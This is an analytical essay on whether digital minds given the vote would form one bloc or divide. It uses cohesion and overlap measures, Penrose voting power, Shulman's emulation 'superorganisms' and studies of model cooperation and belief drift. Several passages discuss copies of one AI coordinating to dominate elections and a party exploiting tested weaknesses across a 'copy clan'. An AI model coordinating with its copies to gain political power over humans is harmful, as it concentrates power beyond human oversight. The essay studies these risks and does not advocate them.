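# Would digital minds with the vote form one bloc or divide?

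## The question and what it assumes

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. The term covers both trained AI systems and emulations, which would reproduce the workings of a human brain in software. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such minds could deserve moral consideration, legal rights or a vote. No digital mind has a vote today. If some did, the consequences for everyone else would depend a great deal on whether they voted together or split as human electorates do.

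Asking how digital minds would vote assumes, for the sake of argument, that some of them qualify. Whether any of them is conscious is a separate, long dispute. The question also assumes something about who exactly would hold the vote, which is not obvious and depends on how these minds come into being.

### How a digital mind comes about

The AI systems that now answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language are first pretrained. A developer gives a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides what values to train it towards. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, a socialist pamphlet as readily as a libertarian one.

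Further training narrows that range. The developer chooses a value specification, a document or training target that sets out how the model should think and behave. Human raters or other models score sample responses against it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Much of how a model talks about politics comes from this stage, including whether it gives an opinion at all.

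The developer then runs many copies of the finished model. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own memory and tasks and works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. One instance may be drafting a tenant's complaint while another, with identical weights, drafts the landlord's reply. All the instances that descend from one trained model, or from one scanned brain, make up a lineage.

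To make an emulation, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings in software. If they succeeded with a single person's brain, the first instance would wake up with that person's memories, loyalties and party preference. Scanning a thousand volunteers would produce a thousand lineages that already disagreed about politics. But emulations need not keep that variety. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation named Emma, whom a company builds from the scans of thousands of people. The company tests her, edits her goals, erases her memory when she makes unwelcome choices, and sells copies of the result. This process closely resembles training towards a value specification.

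Emulations are also much further off. Bradley and Saad note that researchers have only recently begun to simulate a nematode's whole nervous system, which has 302 neurons, and say that a detailed human emulation may be decades away, if it ever comes. Nearly all the evidence about how digital minds might vote therefore concerns trained models.

Both kinds of mind are easy to copy. Building one takes far more computation than running it, so its owner profits by running many copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition. An electoral register of digital minds could therefore change almost completely between elections.

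Lawmakers would have to decide who counts as a voter. If each lineage had one vote, there would be one digital voter per model or scanned brain, and copies would share a ballot and so could not vote differently. Under a rule of one vote per instance, the number of votes would depend on how much hardware somebody was willing to pay for. Shulman and Bostrom mention a compromise in which a person who makes duplicates of themselves has to share their voting power with the copies. One vote per instance is the natural rule to assume, because it is the closest to "one person, one vote" and the one under which the question of blocs matters most.

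### Where the law stands

No jurisdiction gives AI systems a vote, and American law does not recognise them as legal persons. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Corporations are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be held liable for harms, but they cannot vote. A state could therefore recognise AI systems as legal persons without giving them the vote.

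Several states have moved to rule out even the first step, legal personhood. In a September commentary for AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola count four states that have barred AI personhood by statute (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) and twelve that have seen such bills since 2022. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates Idaho's ban to 1 July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the early bills had more to do with legal rights for rivers and animals than with software. The newer bills target AI directly, and those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from such things as marriage and property. Tennessee's governor signed the most recent of the four statutes in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

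Public support for giving digital minds the vote looks thin. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked what proportion of citizens would come to favour various protections. The median answer was 50% for basic protection from harm and 30% for civil rights beyond that. Fifty people answered each question and their answers differed widely, so the figures are only a rough guide to informed opinion. Civil rights is also a broader category than the vote, which might well attract less support.

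### The arguments over political rights

Bradley and Saad use Emma to make the case for political rights. She lives under laws and economic rules that she had no part in making. She cannot vote, own property or sign a contract, and the company stops her from developing political views because it wants a product that offends no customer. They argue that a rational agent with her capacities has a significant interest in a say over the arrangements that affect her, so shutting her out plausibly wrongs her. They think appointing a welfare officer to speak for her would help but fall far short, because the company cannot secure her representation in the wider political system. They conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they can treat them ethically, but they do not propose registering them as voters. Anyone who does want to register them faces a problem, because a company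 that can stop Emma from forming political views could presumably also give her some.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer one objection to AI rights in general, which is that nobody could lawfully switch off a dangerous AI system if it were a person. They argue that the ordinary American rules for balancing rights, together with due process, would permit a mandatory off-switch as long as it suspended the system reversibly and stored its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to defend. They do not think present language models qualify as persons. The off-switch they defend is compatible with a right to go on existing, but a right to vote would need a further argument.

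Other writers argue only for economic rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people do not share. Because this could lead to conflict, they want such systems to be able to own property and make contracts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also makes a case for letting digital minds own property, make contracts and sue, but it warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over by giving them legitimate power.

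The most detailed recent case against AI personhood is *The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute. They argue that human personhood belongs to an enduring subject whose experiences can go well or badly. They doubt that present neural networks are conscious at all, and they think that a system running as a swarm of copies would have the wrong kind of consciousness even if it had some. They also reject corporate personhood for AI, because almost any right would become a means of gaining more. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) focuses on accountability. It describes AI companies that claim free-speech protection in court for a chatbot's words while disclaiming responsibility for their effects.

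These writers' arguments about the vote itself are nearly always about copying. Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that AI systems are clonable, so they would rapidly outweigh all human voters once they had the vote. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the blanket bans, also worry that a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters, and that power might concentrate in the company or in some AI "hive mind". They suggest that a ban on AI voting alone would deal with this better than a ban on personhood. They also raise the opposite possibility, that taking part in elections might teach AI agents civic norms. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate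 the creation of such minds.

Much depends on the word "reliably" there. A billion new voters who disagree with one another do not outweigh any particular group. The argument from copying requires the copies to vote alike, or to vote as their maker wishes. Its proponents mostly assume this, and it may be true. But Shulman and Bostrom also remark that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, which gives little reason to expect them to vote as a bloc.

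### Why a bloc would matter

A voting bloc is a group whose members vote the same way far more often than you would expect from their numbers and the issues. For example, if 90% of all voters support a measure, 90% support among digital voters is not a sign of a bloc.

Whether digital voters change a result can depend on how much they agree, as well as on how many there are. If 100 million humans divide 52 to 48 in favour of a measure, it leads by 4 million votes. Ten million digital voters will defeat it if they all vote against it. If they divide 60 to 40 against, they reduce the lead by only 2 million, and the measure passes.

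With a billion digital voters, a 51 to 49 split yields a margin of 20 million, five times the human one, so the digital vote would usually decide the result even without a bloc. Whether digital voters formed a bloc would still affect who loses. If they were divided, humans on the losing side of one measure would have hundreds of millions of digital allies and could hope to win the next. Against a solid bloc, humans would lose every time they disagreed with it and would have nobody to persuade.

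Northern Ireland is an example of the second situation. The Ulster Unionist Party won every general election to its parliament from 1921 until London suspended it in 1972, and the mostly Catholic nationalist minority never came close to forming a government. A minority in this position has little reason to trust elections. Digital minds could end up in it as easily as humans. If they were few and voted as a bloc, a human majority that persistently disliked them could outvote them indefinitely.

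Political scientists explain much of the difference between shifting and permanent majorities by cleavages, which are lasting social divisions, such as class or religion, along which people vote and organise. The effect depends on whether different cleavages divide people into the same groups. In a town that quarrels over rent control and Sunday shopping, the cleavages are reinforcing if nearly all the tenants go to church and nearly all the landlords do not, because people then face the same opponents in both quarrels. The cleavages are cross-cutting if churchgoing is equally common among tenants and landlords. A tenant who fights her landlord over rent control may then need his help to oppose Sunday shopping.

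Digital minds with the vote could form one bloc, several blocs or none. In a single bloc, models from every developer would vote alike, and knowing that a voter was digital would be enough to predict the vote. If there were several blocs, perhaps one for each lineage or developer, each would vote together but disagree with the others. Humans could then find coalition partners, though a handful of companies might in effect hold the votes. If there were no blocs, instances of one model would disagree about as often as human neighbours do. The pattern could also differ by issue. Digital minds might divide over road tolls but unite over their own legal status, where they would have a common interest.

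### What evidence there is

No one appears to have studied an electorate of digital minds with the vote. The closest work uses AI agents to stand in for human voters or parties. A thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), builds "digital twins" of citizens and tests whether they can recover a person's views on proposals that person has not judged. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) trains agents on the commitments of political parties, has them negotiate a coalition, and compares the result with the agreement the real parties adopted. Both measure success by how closely the agents match the humans. They therefore bear on whether an instance could vote as its principal would wish, but offer little evidence of what the instance would choose for itself.

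The flaws in these simulations may be more informative than the successes. *FlockVote* (2025), which uses AI agents to simulate American presidential elections, cites earlier findings that such agents bring their own political biases to the role. If all instances leaned the same way, these biases would make them vote more alike. The agents also change their answers when a researcher rewords a question without changing its meaning, and their answers can differ from run to run even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Both effects would divide their votes.

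All the other evidence is indirect. Philosophers and decision theorists have worked out what copies of one mind should do when their goals match or differ, but the conclusions depend on which goals the copies are assumed to have. Researchers have measured how current models from many developers answer political questions, but nobody had told those models they were voting, and their developers had often trained them to avoid taking sides. Political science has a long record of elections and legislatures with real stakes, but none of the voters were copies of one another.

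## Measuring whether a group votes as a bloc

To tell a bloc from a group that happens to agree, you need to know how united the group was and how far everyone else voted the other way. Political scientists have standard measures for both, based on the number of yes and no votes in each group.

### How united the group is

Stuart Rice proposed the usual measure of unity in 1925, for studying parties in legislatures. The Rice index, or cohesion score, is the share of a group voting yes minus the share voting no, with any minus sign dropped:

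cohesion = |yes − no| ÷ (yes + no)

An even split scores 0 and a unanimous vote scores 1. If 360 digital voters vote yes and 40 vote no, their cohesion is (360 − 40) ÷ 400, or 0.8. A 70–30 vote would be a landslide in a national election but scores only 0.4. Janda, in *Political Parties*, uses the index to compare parties across countries and labels a party at 0.8 "highly cohesive" and one at 0.4 "not cohesive". Those labels are for legislators, who have party leaders pressing them to vote together. A score of 0.4 would be more striking among ordinary voters, who have nobody instructing them.

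Small groups can score high by chance. If three voters each toss a coin, they all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, which gives an average cohesion of 0.5. Ten coin-tossers average about 0.25, and 400 average about 0.04. So a high score means little if the law gives each lineage one vote and there are only ten. The same problem is harder when researchers compare the answers of a dozen AI models.

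### How far the vote follows the group line

Cohesion describes one group at a time. Cramér's V, the overlap score, measures how sharply a vote divided digital voters from humans. It is 0 if both groups voted yes in the same proportion, and 1 if all the humans voted one way and all the digital voters the other.

Take an electorate of 600 humans and 400 digital voters. In case (a), the humans split 300 to 300 and the digital voters vote 360 to 40 in favour. Altogether 660 of the 1,000 voters say yes. If being digital made no difference, 66% of each group would have voted yes, which is 396 humans and 264 digital voters. The actual numbers are 300 and 360, so both are 96 away from what you would expect, and so are the two counts of no votes. For each of the four counts, square the difference and divide it by the expected number. The results add up to about 171, a sum that statisticians call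 chi-square. The overlap score is then

V = √(chi-square ÷ (n × m))

where n is the number of voters and m is the number of groups or the number of voting options, whichever is smaller, minus one. Here n is 1,000 and m is 1, so V is about 0.41.

In case (b), the digital voters vote as before, but 60 humans vote in favour and 540 against. The same calculation gives a chi-square of about 631 and an overlap of about 0.79. In case (c), the digital vote is again the same, but 540 humans vote in favour and 60 against.

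| Case | Human vote (yes–no) | Digital vote (yes–no) | Human cohesion | Digital cohesion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 300–300 | 360–40 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| (b) | 60–540 | 360–40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| (c) | 540–60 | 360–40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The digital voters are equally united in all three cases, but the overlap ranges from 0 to nearly 0.8. A united digital group therefore divides the electorate in two only if humans also unite against it. In case (a), 300 humans are on the winning side with the digital voters and have no reason to see the result as a defeat by machines. In case (b), the two groups are opposed, and the digital voters lose because there are fewer of them.

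When the groups are roughly these sizes and the vote is fairly close, the overlap score is near the gap between the percentages of the two groups that vote yes. That gap is 40 percentage points in case (a) and 80 in case (b).

A high overlap does not show which group is the bloc, though, so it has to be read together with the cohesion score. If all 600 humans vote yes and the digital voters split 200 to 200, the overlap is 0.61, but the digital group's cohesion is 0 and the humans are the only bloc.

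### Measures of crossing divisions

Political scientists have also used Cramér's V to measure how closely two social divisions align. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway 2011) describes two imaginary societies, Saturn and Jupiter. In each, half the people are Blue and half Green, and half follow the Alpha religion and half Beta. In Saturn the two divisions are fully reinforcing, so every Blue is an Alpha and every Green is a Beta. In Jupiter they are fully cross-cutting, so each religion is half Blue and half Green.

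Selway defines cross-cuttingness as 1 minus Cramér's V, so Saturn scores 0 and Jupiter scores 1. He applies the measure to 1,088 Swiss people from a 1996 survey, comparing the language they speak at home with their religion. German and French speakers are both fairly evenly divided between Protestants and Catholics, but 185 of the 188 Italian speakers are Catholic. Chi-square is 381. There are five language groups and seven religious ones, so m is 4, V is about 0.30 and cross-cuttingness is 0.704. Israel has the lowest score for language and religion in his data, because Arabic speakers there are overwhelmingly Muslim and almost all Hebrew speakers are Jewish.

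The overlap score for digital voters uses the same arithmetic as Selway's, but Selway compares two social divisions, while this score compares a group line (human or digital) with a vote. Hooghe and Marks (2024) make a similar kind of comparison in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, where they treat a cleavage as the extent to which a social group is over-represented in a political party. They find that education now structures the vote in Western Europe for green and libertarian parties and for nationalist and traditionalist parties, and that the social divide is much sharper in these parties than in centre-left and centre-right ones. An overlap of 0.79 in one vote is far from enough to show a cleavage, because a vote records choices made on a single day, while people keep their language and religion for most of their lives. Selway notes that some political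 scientists would also require the groups to have shared attitudes and their own organisations.

Rae and Taylor had proposed a measure based on pairs of people in 1970. As Selway sets it out, you take every possible pair and count those who are in the same group on one division but in different groups on the other. The score is these pairs as a share of all pairs. In a large population it equals

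Σp(x)² + Σp(y)² − 2Σp(xy)²

where p(x) is the share of people in each group on one division, p(y) is the share in each group on the other, and p(xy) is the share in each combination of the two. For votes, this means counting pairs who belong to the same kind but vote differently, or belong to different kinds but vote the same way. In case (a), 45% of pairs fit that description, and in case (b) only 18% do.

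The pairwise measure is easy to picture, but it also depends on the size and number of the groups. Jupiter scores 0.5, while a society with three colour groups of equal size and three religions of equal size, which cut across each other just as completely, scores 0.44. This matters for digital voters because nobody knows how many there would be. Suppose there are 990 humans and 10 digital voters, and 90% of each group vote yes. The pairwise score is 0.19, almost the same as in case (b), even though the two groups vote yes at the same rate here and are opposed in case (b). Cramér's V is the better choice for this question because it is 0 in this electorate and 0.79 in case (b).

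### Why a small bloc can matter

The overlap score stays low for a very small group, even if the group votes unanimously and swings the result. The geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 how much a small bloc can achieve. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) credits him with the first properly scientific treatment of voting power, which other scholars overlooked for decades.

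Penrose imagined a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together, among "indifferent" voters who in effect toss coins. If a million voters toss coins, the gap between yes and no is typically about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million, and is equally likely to favour either side. A bloc of 1,000 voting yes loses only when the other voters favour no by more than 1,000, which happens about 16% of the time. The bloc therefore gets its way about 84% of the time, although it makes up only about 0.1% of the electorate. A bloc of 2,000 would get its way about 98% of the time, and a single voter would be on the winning side about 50.04% of the time.

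Penrose measured power by how far this chance exceeds one half, which is 0.34 for the bloc of 1,000. In a 1952 book he doubled the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives the bloc a score of 0.68. If the other voters split evenly, the overlap between bloc membership and the vote is only about 0.03, so anyone who looked only at the overlap score would miss a bloc that decides a large share of elections.

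Votes in real elections do not behave like independent coin tosses, which greatly weakens the result. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model against election results. If voters tossed coins, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with a hundred times as many voters as another would have margins a tenth as large. The curve that best fits state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 implies margins about half as large for the same difference in size. They found the same pattern in elections to Congress, to American state legislatures and to national office in Europe. Large electorates are therefore much less likely to come close to a tie than the model implies.

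The reason is that voters' opinions shift together. A recession or a scandal moves opinion across a whole region or country, and these swings do not cancel out as coin tosses do. To confirm this, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each congressional district, removed the national swing from every election, and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. Without the swings, margins shrank almost exactly in line with the square-root rule.

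To model a swing simply, suppose that all the other voters share one probability of voting yes, which varies between elections around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Gelman and colleagues mention this model as a first improvement on coin tosses, though they think it is still too simple. Against a million such voters, a bloc of 1,000 gets its way about 50.4% of the time, hardly more often than a single voter does. To get back to 84%, it would need about 100,000 members.

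That is a hundredfold increase, which would be very hard for a human pressure group to achieve. Digital voters might only need more hardware, if each instance has a vote. So the objection to Penrose's model answers the worry about a tiny bloc, but it offers little reassurance about one that can copy itself.

Swings would also occur among digital voters. Gelman and colleagues discuss some models that arrange voters in a tree, where those on nearby branches tend to vote alike. Instances would fit such a tree well because each instance belongs to a lineage and each lineage to a developer. If a retrained model replaced an old one, all the instances on a branch might change their votes at once.

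All these calculations depend on the assumption that the bloc is united, and people have been wrong about that before. Felsenthal and Machover describe how Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, worried that each state's representatives would all vote together, which would give the large states too much power. He made a rough attempt to measure that power. He had good reason to do so, but the blocs did not form. Party, region and economic interest divided the representatives far more than their home states did.

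### Where the scores mislead

Cohesion scores are easiest to misread when nearly everyone agrees. In case (c), the digital voters score 0.8 for cohesion on a measure that almost everybody supports. A group that votes mostly on uncontroversial matters will look like a bloc if judged only by its average cohesion. Researchers can leave out the most lopsided votes before averaging, but the average then depends on the cutoff they choose. It is safer to check the overlap score too, which is 0 in case (c). If the whole electorate is unanimous, the overlap score is undefined because there is no division to compare with the group line.

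A cohesion score can also miss blocs if it is calculated for the wrong group. Suppose 200 of the 400 digital voters are instances of one model and all vote yes, while the other 200 are instances of a rival model and all vote no. Digital voters as a whole have a cohesion of 0, which suggests that there is no bloc, but each lineage has a cohesion of 1, and the overlap between lineage and vote within the digital electorate is also 1. To find out whether there is one bloc, several or none, you would have to calculate the scores for all digital voters together, then for each developer and each lineage.

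Abstention needs particular care with digital minds because developers often train current models to avoid taking sides. The Rice index leaves out anyone who does not vote. If only 40 of the 400 digital voters take part and they split 36 to 4, digital cohesion is still 0.8, but it describes only a tenth of the group. If the humans split 300 to 300, the overlap among votes cast is 0.19. Counting abstention as a third choice raises the overlap to 0.92, because 360 digital voters abstained and no humans did. Which figure matters depends on the voting rules. If a proposal needs the support of half of all registered voters, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Felsenthal and Machover point out that for a permanent member of the UN Security Council, abstaining has a different effect from voting either yes or no.

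One vote is also too little evidence of a pattern. Researchers usually calculate cohesion for each of a series of votes and take the mean, which Janda prefers where the data allow. But a mean can hide the most important vote. If digital voters have a cohesion of 0.1 on nine ordinary measures and 1.0 on a measure about their own legal status, their mean cohesion is 0.19, and they look thoroughly divided. Selway's measure likewise gives every division equal importance, though he says researchers could add weights. For digital voters, it would be better to report the scores issue by issue.

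A reliable voting pattern doesn't show why a group votes together. Welch and Carlson, who studied roll-call votes in Nebraska, gave three possible reasons why members of a party vote alike. Party leaders may tell them to, they may hold the same beliefs, or they may represent similar constituencies. Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan, so its members have no party leadership, though they do have party loyalties. Researchers can therefore look for the effect of party without the effect of leaders. Instances of one model might likewise vote together because their developer tells them to, because training gave them the same values, or because they work for principals who want the same thing. The scores would be the same in each case. But a bloc that depends on a developer's instructions, unlike one that depends on shared values, could break up as soon as the instructions stopped.

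## Judging whether copies of one mind would vote alike

Copies of one mind are the digital minds most likely to vote as a bloc, because they start out identical. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of an emulated brain would come to act as one. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such emulations would presumably also vote for those aims.

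### Shulman's argument

The argument starts from the premise that every copy of a saved emulation begins with the same motives and loyalties. Whoever holds the saved file can learn what these are by putting copies through staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests, and by watching the software as it runs.

Experience might then change the copies in different ways, so Shulman next considers limiting it. After a limited time, each copy consents to deletion and is replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. A government could staff a whole police force or bureaucracy this way and keep its members from drifting apart.

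Some digital minds might consent to being deleted and replaced with a copy saved the night before. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a working duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. A mind that held this view might regard being deleted and replaced as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

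The last step in the argument is that economic competition would favor lineages whose members accept deletion. Such a lineage can save a worker at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's task, delete the copy and start again from the saved version. It can also try a thousand teaching methods on a thousand copies and build the next generation from the one that learned best. In a free market, owners would keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let one lineage outbid the rest for the machines they all need to exist. These superorganisms would make up most of the emulated population and, with one vote per instance, most of the digital electorate.

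### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that creatures with the same values do coordinate better, though perhaps not by much. Minds with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, and he thinks property rights, contracts and trade would give emulations most of the gains that Shulman expects from unity.

Hanson also thinks unity has drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A lineage that keeps going back to a single saved state loses those adaptations. If it lets the copies keep them, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of resources. He adds that both evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups and much weaker loyalty in large ones, and that values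 are better integrated in a firm than in a nation.

The first step of Shulman's argument, that copies start with the same motives, stands because Hanson does not dispute it. The claim about competition is the weakest, since it holds only if the gains from unity exceed the loss of specialised skill, and neither writer has data on that. In a later note, Hanson accepts that all workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result. That could produce occupational blocs, with most accountants from one lineage and most welders from another.

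Hanson's point about coordination matters less for voting than for war or business. Soldiers who share the same values still have to get to the right place at the right time. In a yes-or-no vote, copies with the same values and information will vote the same way without coordinating.

Resetting seems the most far-fetched step for emulations, because an emulation would have to give up its recent life. It is already ordinary practice for present-day AI systems, which start each new conversation from the same weights and remember earlier ones only if somebody has given them a memory.

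### Goals that refer to their holder

Copies with the same motives can still want different outcomes if their goals are indexical, meaning that the goals refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that each have the goal "that I keep my job" are rivals if there is only one job. A non-indexical goal, such as "that malaria disappears", doesn't refer to its holder, and Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI with such goals produces a population of identically motivated agents.

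Indexical goals, such as each instance's wish to keep running, divide a lineage when its members have to share something out among themselves and unite it when they all stand to gain. Suppose a city runs 2,000 instances of one lineage, half in the tax office and half in the hospital, and has to switch off 1,000 of them. A ballot measure would switch off the ones in the tax office. If every instance wants the best public services and all have the same information, they will all vote the same way. If every instance wants to keep running, they will split 1,000 to 1,000, and their cohesion will be 0. If the measure would instead buy enough hardware for all 2,000, the instances that want to keep running will all vote yes.

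Copies of one mind can share an interest because they are copies. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a set of copies may earn its living from intellectual property that its members embody, such as a rare skill stored in the same file in each of them. All of them would suffer if a pirate sold that file, so all have a reason to vote for strict laws against piracy. But any one copy could also profit by selling it, and Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict such sales.

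Shulman suggests how rivalry between copies might disappear. An emulation that cares only about its future selves, and is about to become two copies, would want each copy to care about the other as much as itself, because that would best serve its wishes. It would therefore want to change their motives in that direction. The developer of a trained model could likewise change copies' motives by choosing a value specification that gives little weight to the model's own survival.

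### Whether copies would turn out

A single vote very rarely decides an election, so a voter who finds voting even slightly inconvenient has little selfish reason to bother. A copy might have more reason, since it could infer that the other copies think as it does and will probably vote if it decides to. This argument works under evidential decision theory, because the copy's decision is good evidence of theirs, but not under causal decision theory, because its decision does not cause theirs.

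Suppose a lineage of a million copies all favour a measure, and one copy thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of following its decision and will otherwise act as it already planned. On the evidential view, that copy's decision to vote is worth about 500,000 votes. But if the lineage is evenly divided over the measure, the decision is evidence that as many opponents as allies will turn out, so the copy gains nothing by it. This reasoning can therefore raise turnout in an existing bloc, but it gives divided copies no reason to vote the same way.

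Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether current models reason like this. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of games, and never at the highest scores. The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation by the model's own payoff, on the grounds that the other player would make the same choice.

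Turning out to vote is more like a game in which many players each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Kundu and colleagues also tested such a game and found cooperation much harder to obtain. Their theory likewise guarantees less as the number of players grows. If each of the other players follows your decision with probability b, and there are n players, the group can fall short of its best joint result by up to 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. When b is 0.99, this limit is 1% for two players and over 99.99% for a thousand, so the theory guarantees almost nothing for a group that large. Elections require less cooperation, because a lineage can win without every member turning out. Kundu and colleagues also cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models held attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory, so later models may find the argument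 for voting more persuasive.

### The effective number of voters

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent variation a group of voters contains:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of voters, and r is the average correlation between two voters' choices. An r of 0 means that one copy's vote doesn't help predict another's, and an r of 1 means that all copies always vote alike.

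*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of the effective number of voters. If N voters each vote yes independently with probability p, the variance of the yes share is p(1 − p) ÷ N. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent voters whose yes share would have that same variance.

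A million copies with an r of 0.05 have an effective number of about 20. Ten million copies would also have about 20, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. Different models can also be highly correlated. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges on a language task.

A lineage with an effective number of 20 has far more power than 20 people. Its yes share varies as much as that of 20 coin-tossers, but it is a share of a million ballots. If the copies vote yes as often as no in the long run, a typical split is about 61% to 39%, which gives one side a lead of around 220,000 votes, compared with about 1,000 for Penrose's million coin-tossers.

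Over a long series of such votes, the average squared cohesion score is 1 divided by the effective number, so an effective number of 20 corresponds to a cohesion of about 0.22. A cohesion of 0.8 would require an r of about 0.64.

For comparison, human voters whose shared swings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points have an r of about 0.01, so a million of them have an effective number of about 100. A lineage with an r of 0.05 would swing a little over twice as far. It would lean noticeably on most measures but fall well short of a bloc.

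Easy questions can inflate r, just as uncontroversial measures inflate cohesion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to repeated judgments by a single model, and calculates r separately for items with correct and incorrect responses. If the two groups were pooled, an accurate model would appear to be repeating itself simply because it accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones. To make the same correction with votes, you would need to compare measures that are about equally popular with everyone else.

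### How far instances of one model diverge

Instances give somewhat different answers even when they have the same instructions and no memories, because models choose their words partly at random. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare, ten times for each version of a case. Depending on the question, the typical configuration gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, against 14% to 20% by chance. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), two runs of the same free-form conversation led to the same verdict on the model's opinion in 117 of 148 cases, or 79%. If those verdicts were evenly balanced yes-or-no votes, r would be about 0.58 and cohesion about 0.76, so a lineage divided only by this randomness would still be fairly united.

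Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested a small Google model on 2,000 political cases, each worded in five ways, and at least four of the five answers agreed in 73% of cases. But all voters read the same ballot paper, so its wording might move a whole lineage in the same direction. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered political questions as many different personas, and rewording the questions shifted the average position of all the personas.

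Experience can have a larger effect on a model's stated views. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts, but on only 10.8% after doing its own web research. GPT-5 changed its position on just 1.7% after web research.

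If a lineage begins as a unanimous bloc, and each instance then has its own experiences and switches sides with probability f, cohesion falls to |1 − 2f| and r falls to (1 − 2f)².

| Experience | Share that switches | Cohesion | r | Effective number (of a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4, web research | 10.8% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4, long reading | 27.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
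| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 113 |

About 39% of the instances would have to switch for r to fall to 0.05. In these results, ordinary research produced far less switching than that, while sustained argument produced more. The debate figure probably overstates how much a real lineage would switch, because every model in the experiment faced an opponent, whereas many instances at work would talk to people who agreed with them. But an instance with a year of memories would have accumulated far more experience than ten rounds of debate provide. Geng and colleagues also found that the models' actions changed along with their stated views, though not always by as much.

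The calculation assumes that the instances have separate experiences. If they all read the same newspaper, they could all switch together, and the lineage would stay united. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the results against all its copies, the "copy clan". A party with access to one instance could test ten thousand slogans on it and send the best to a million siblings. The slogan would work less reliably once their memories had made them different.

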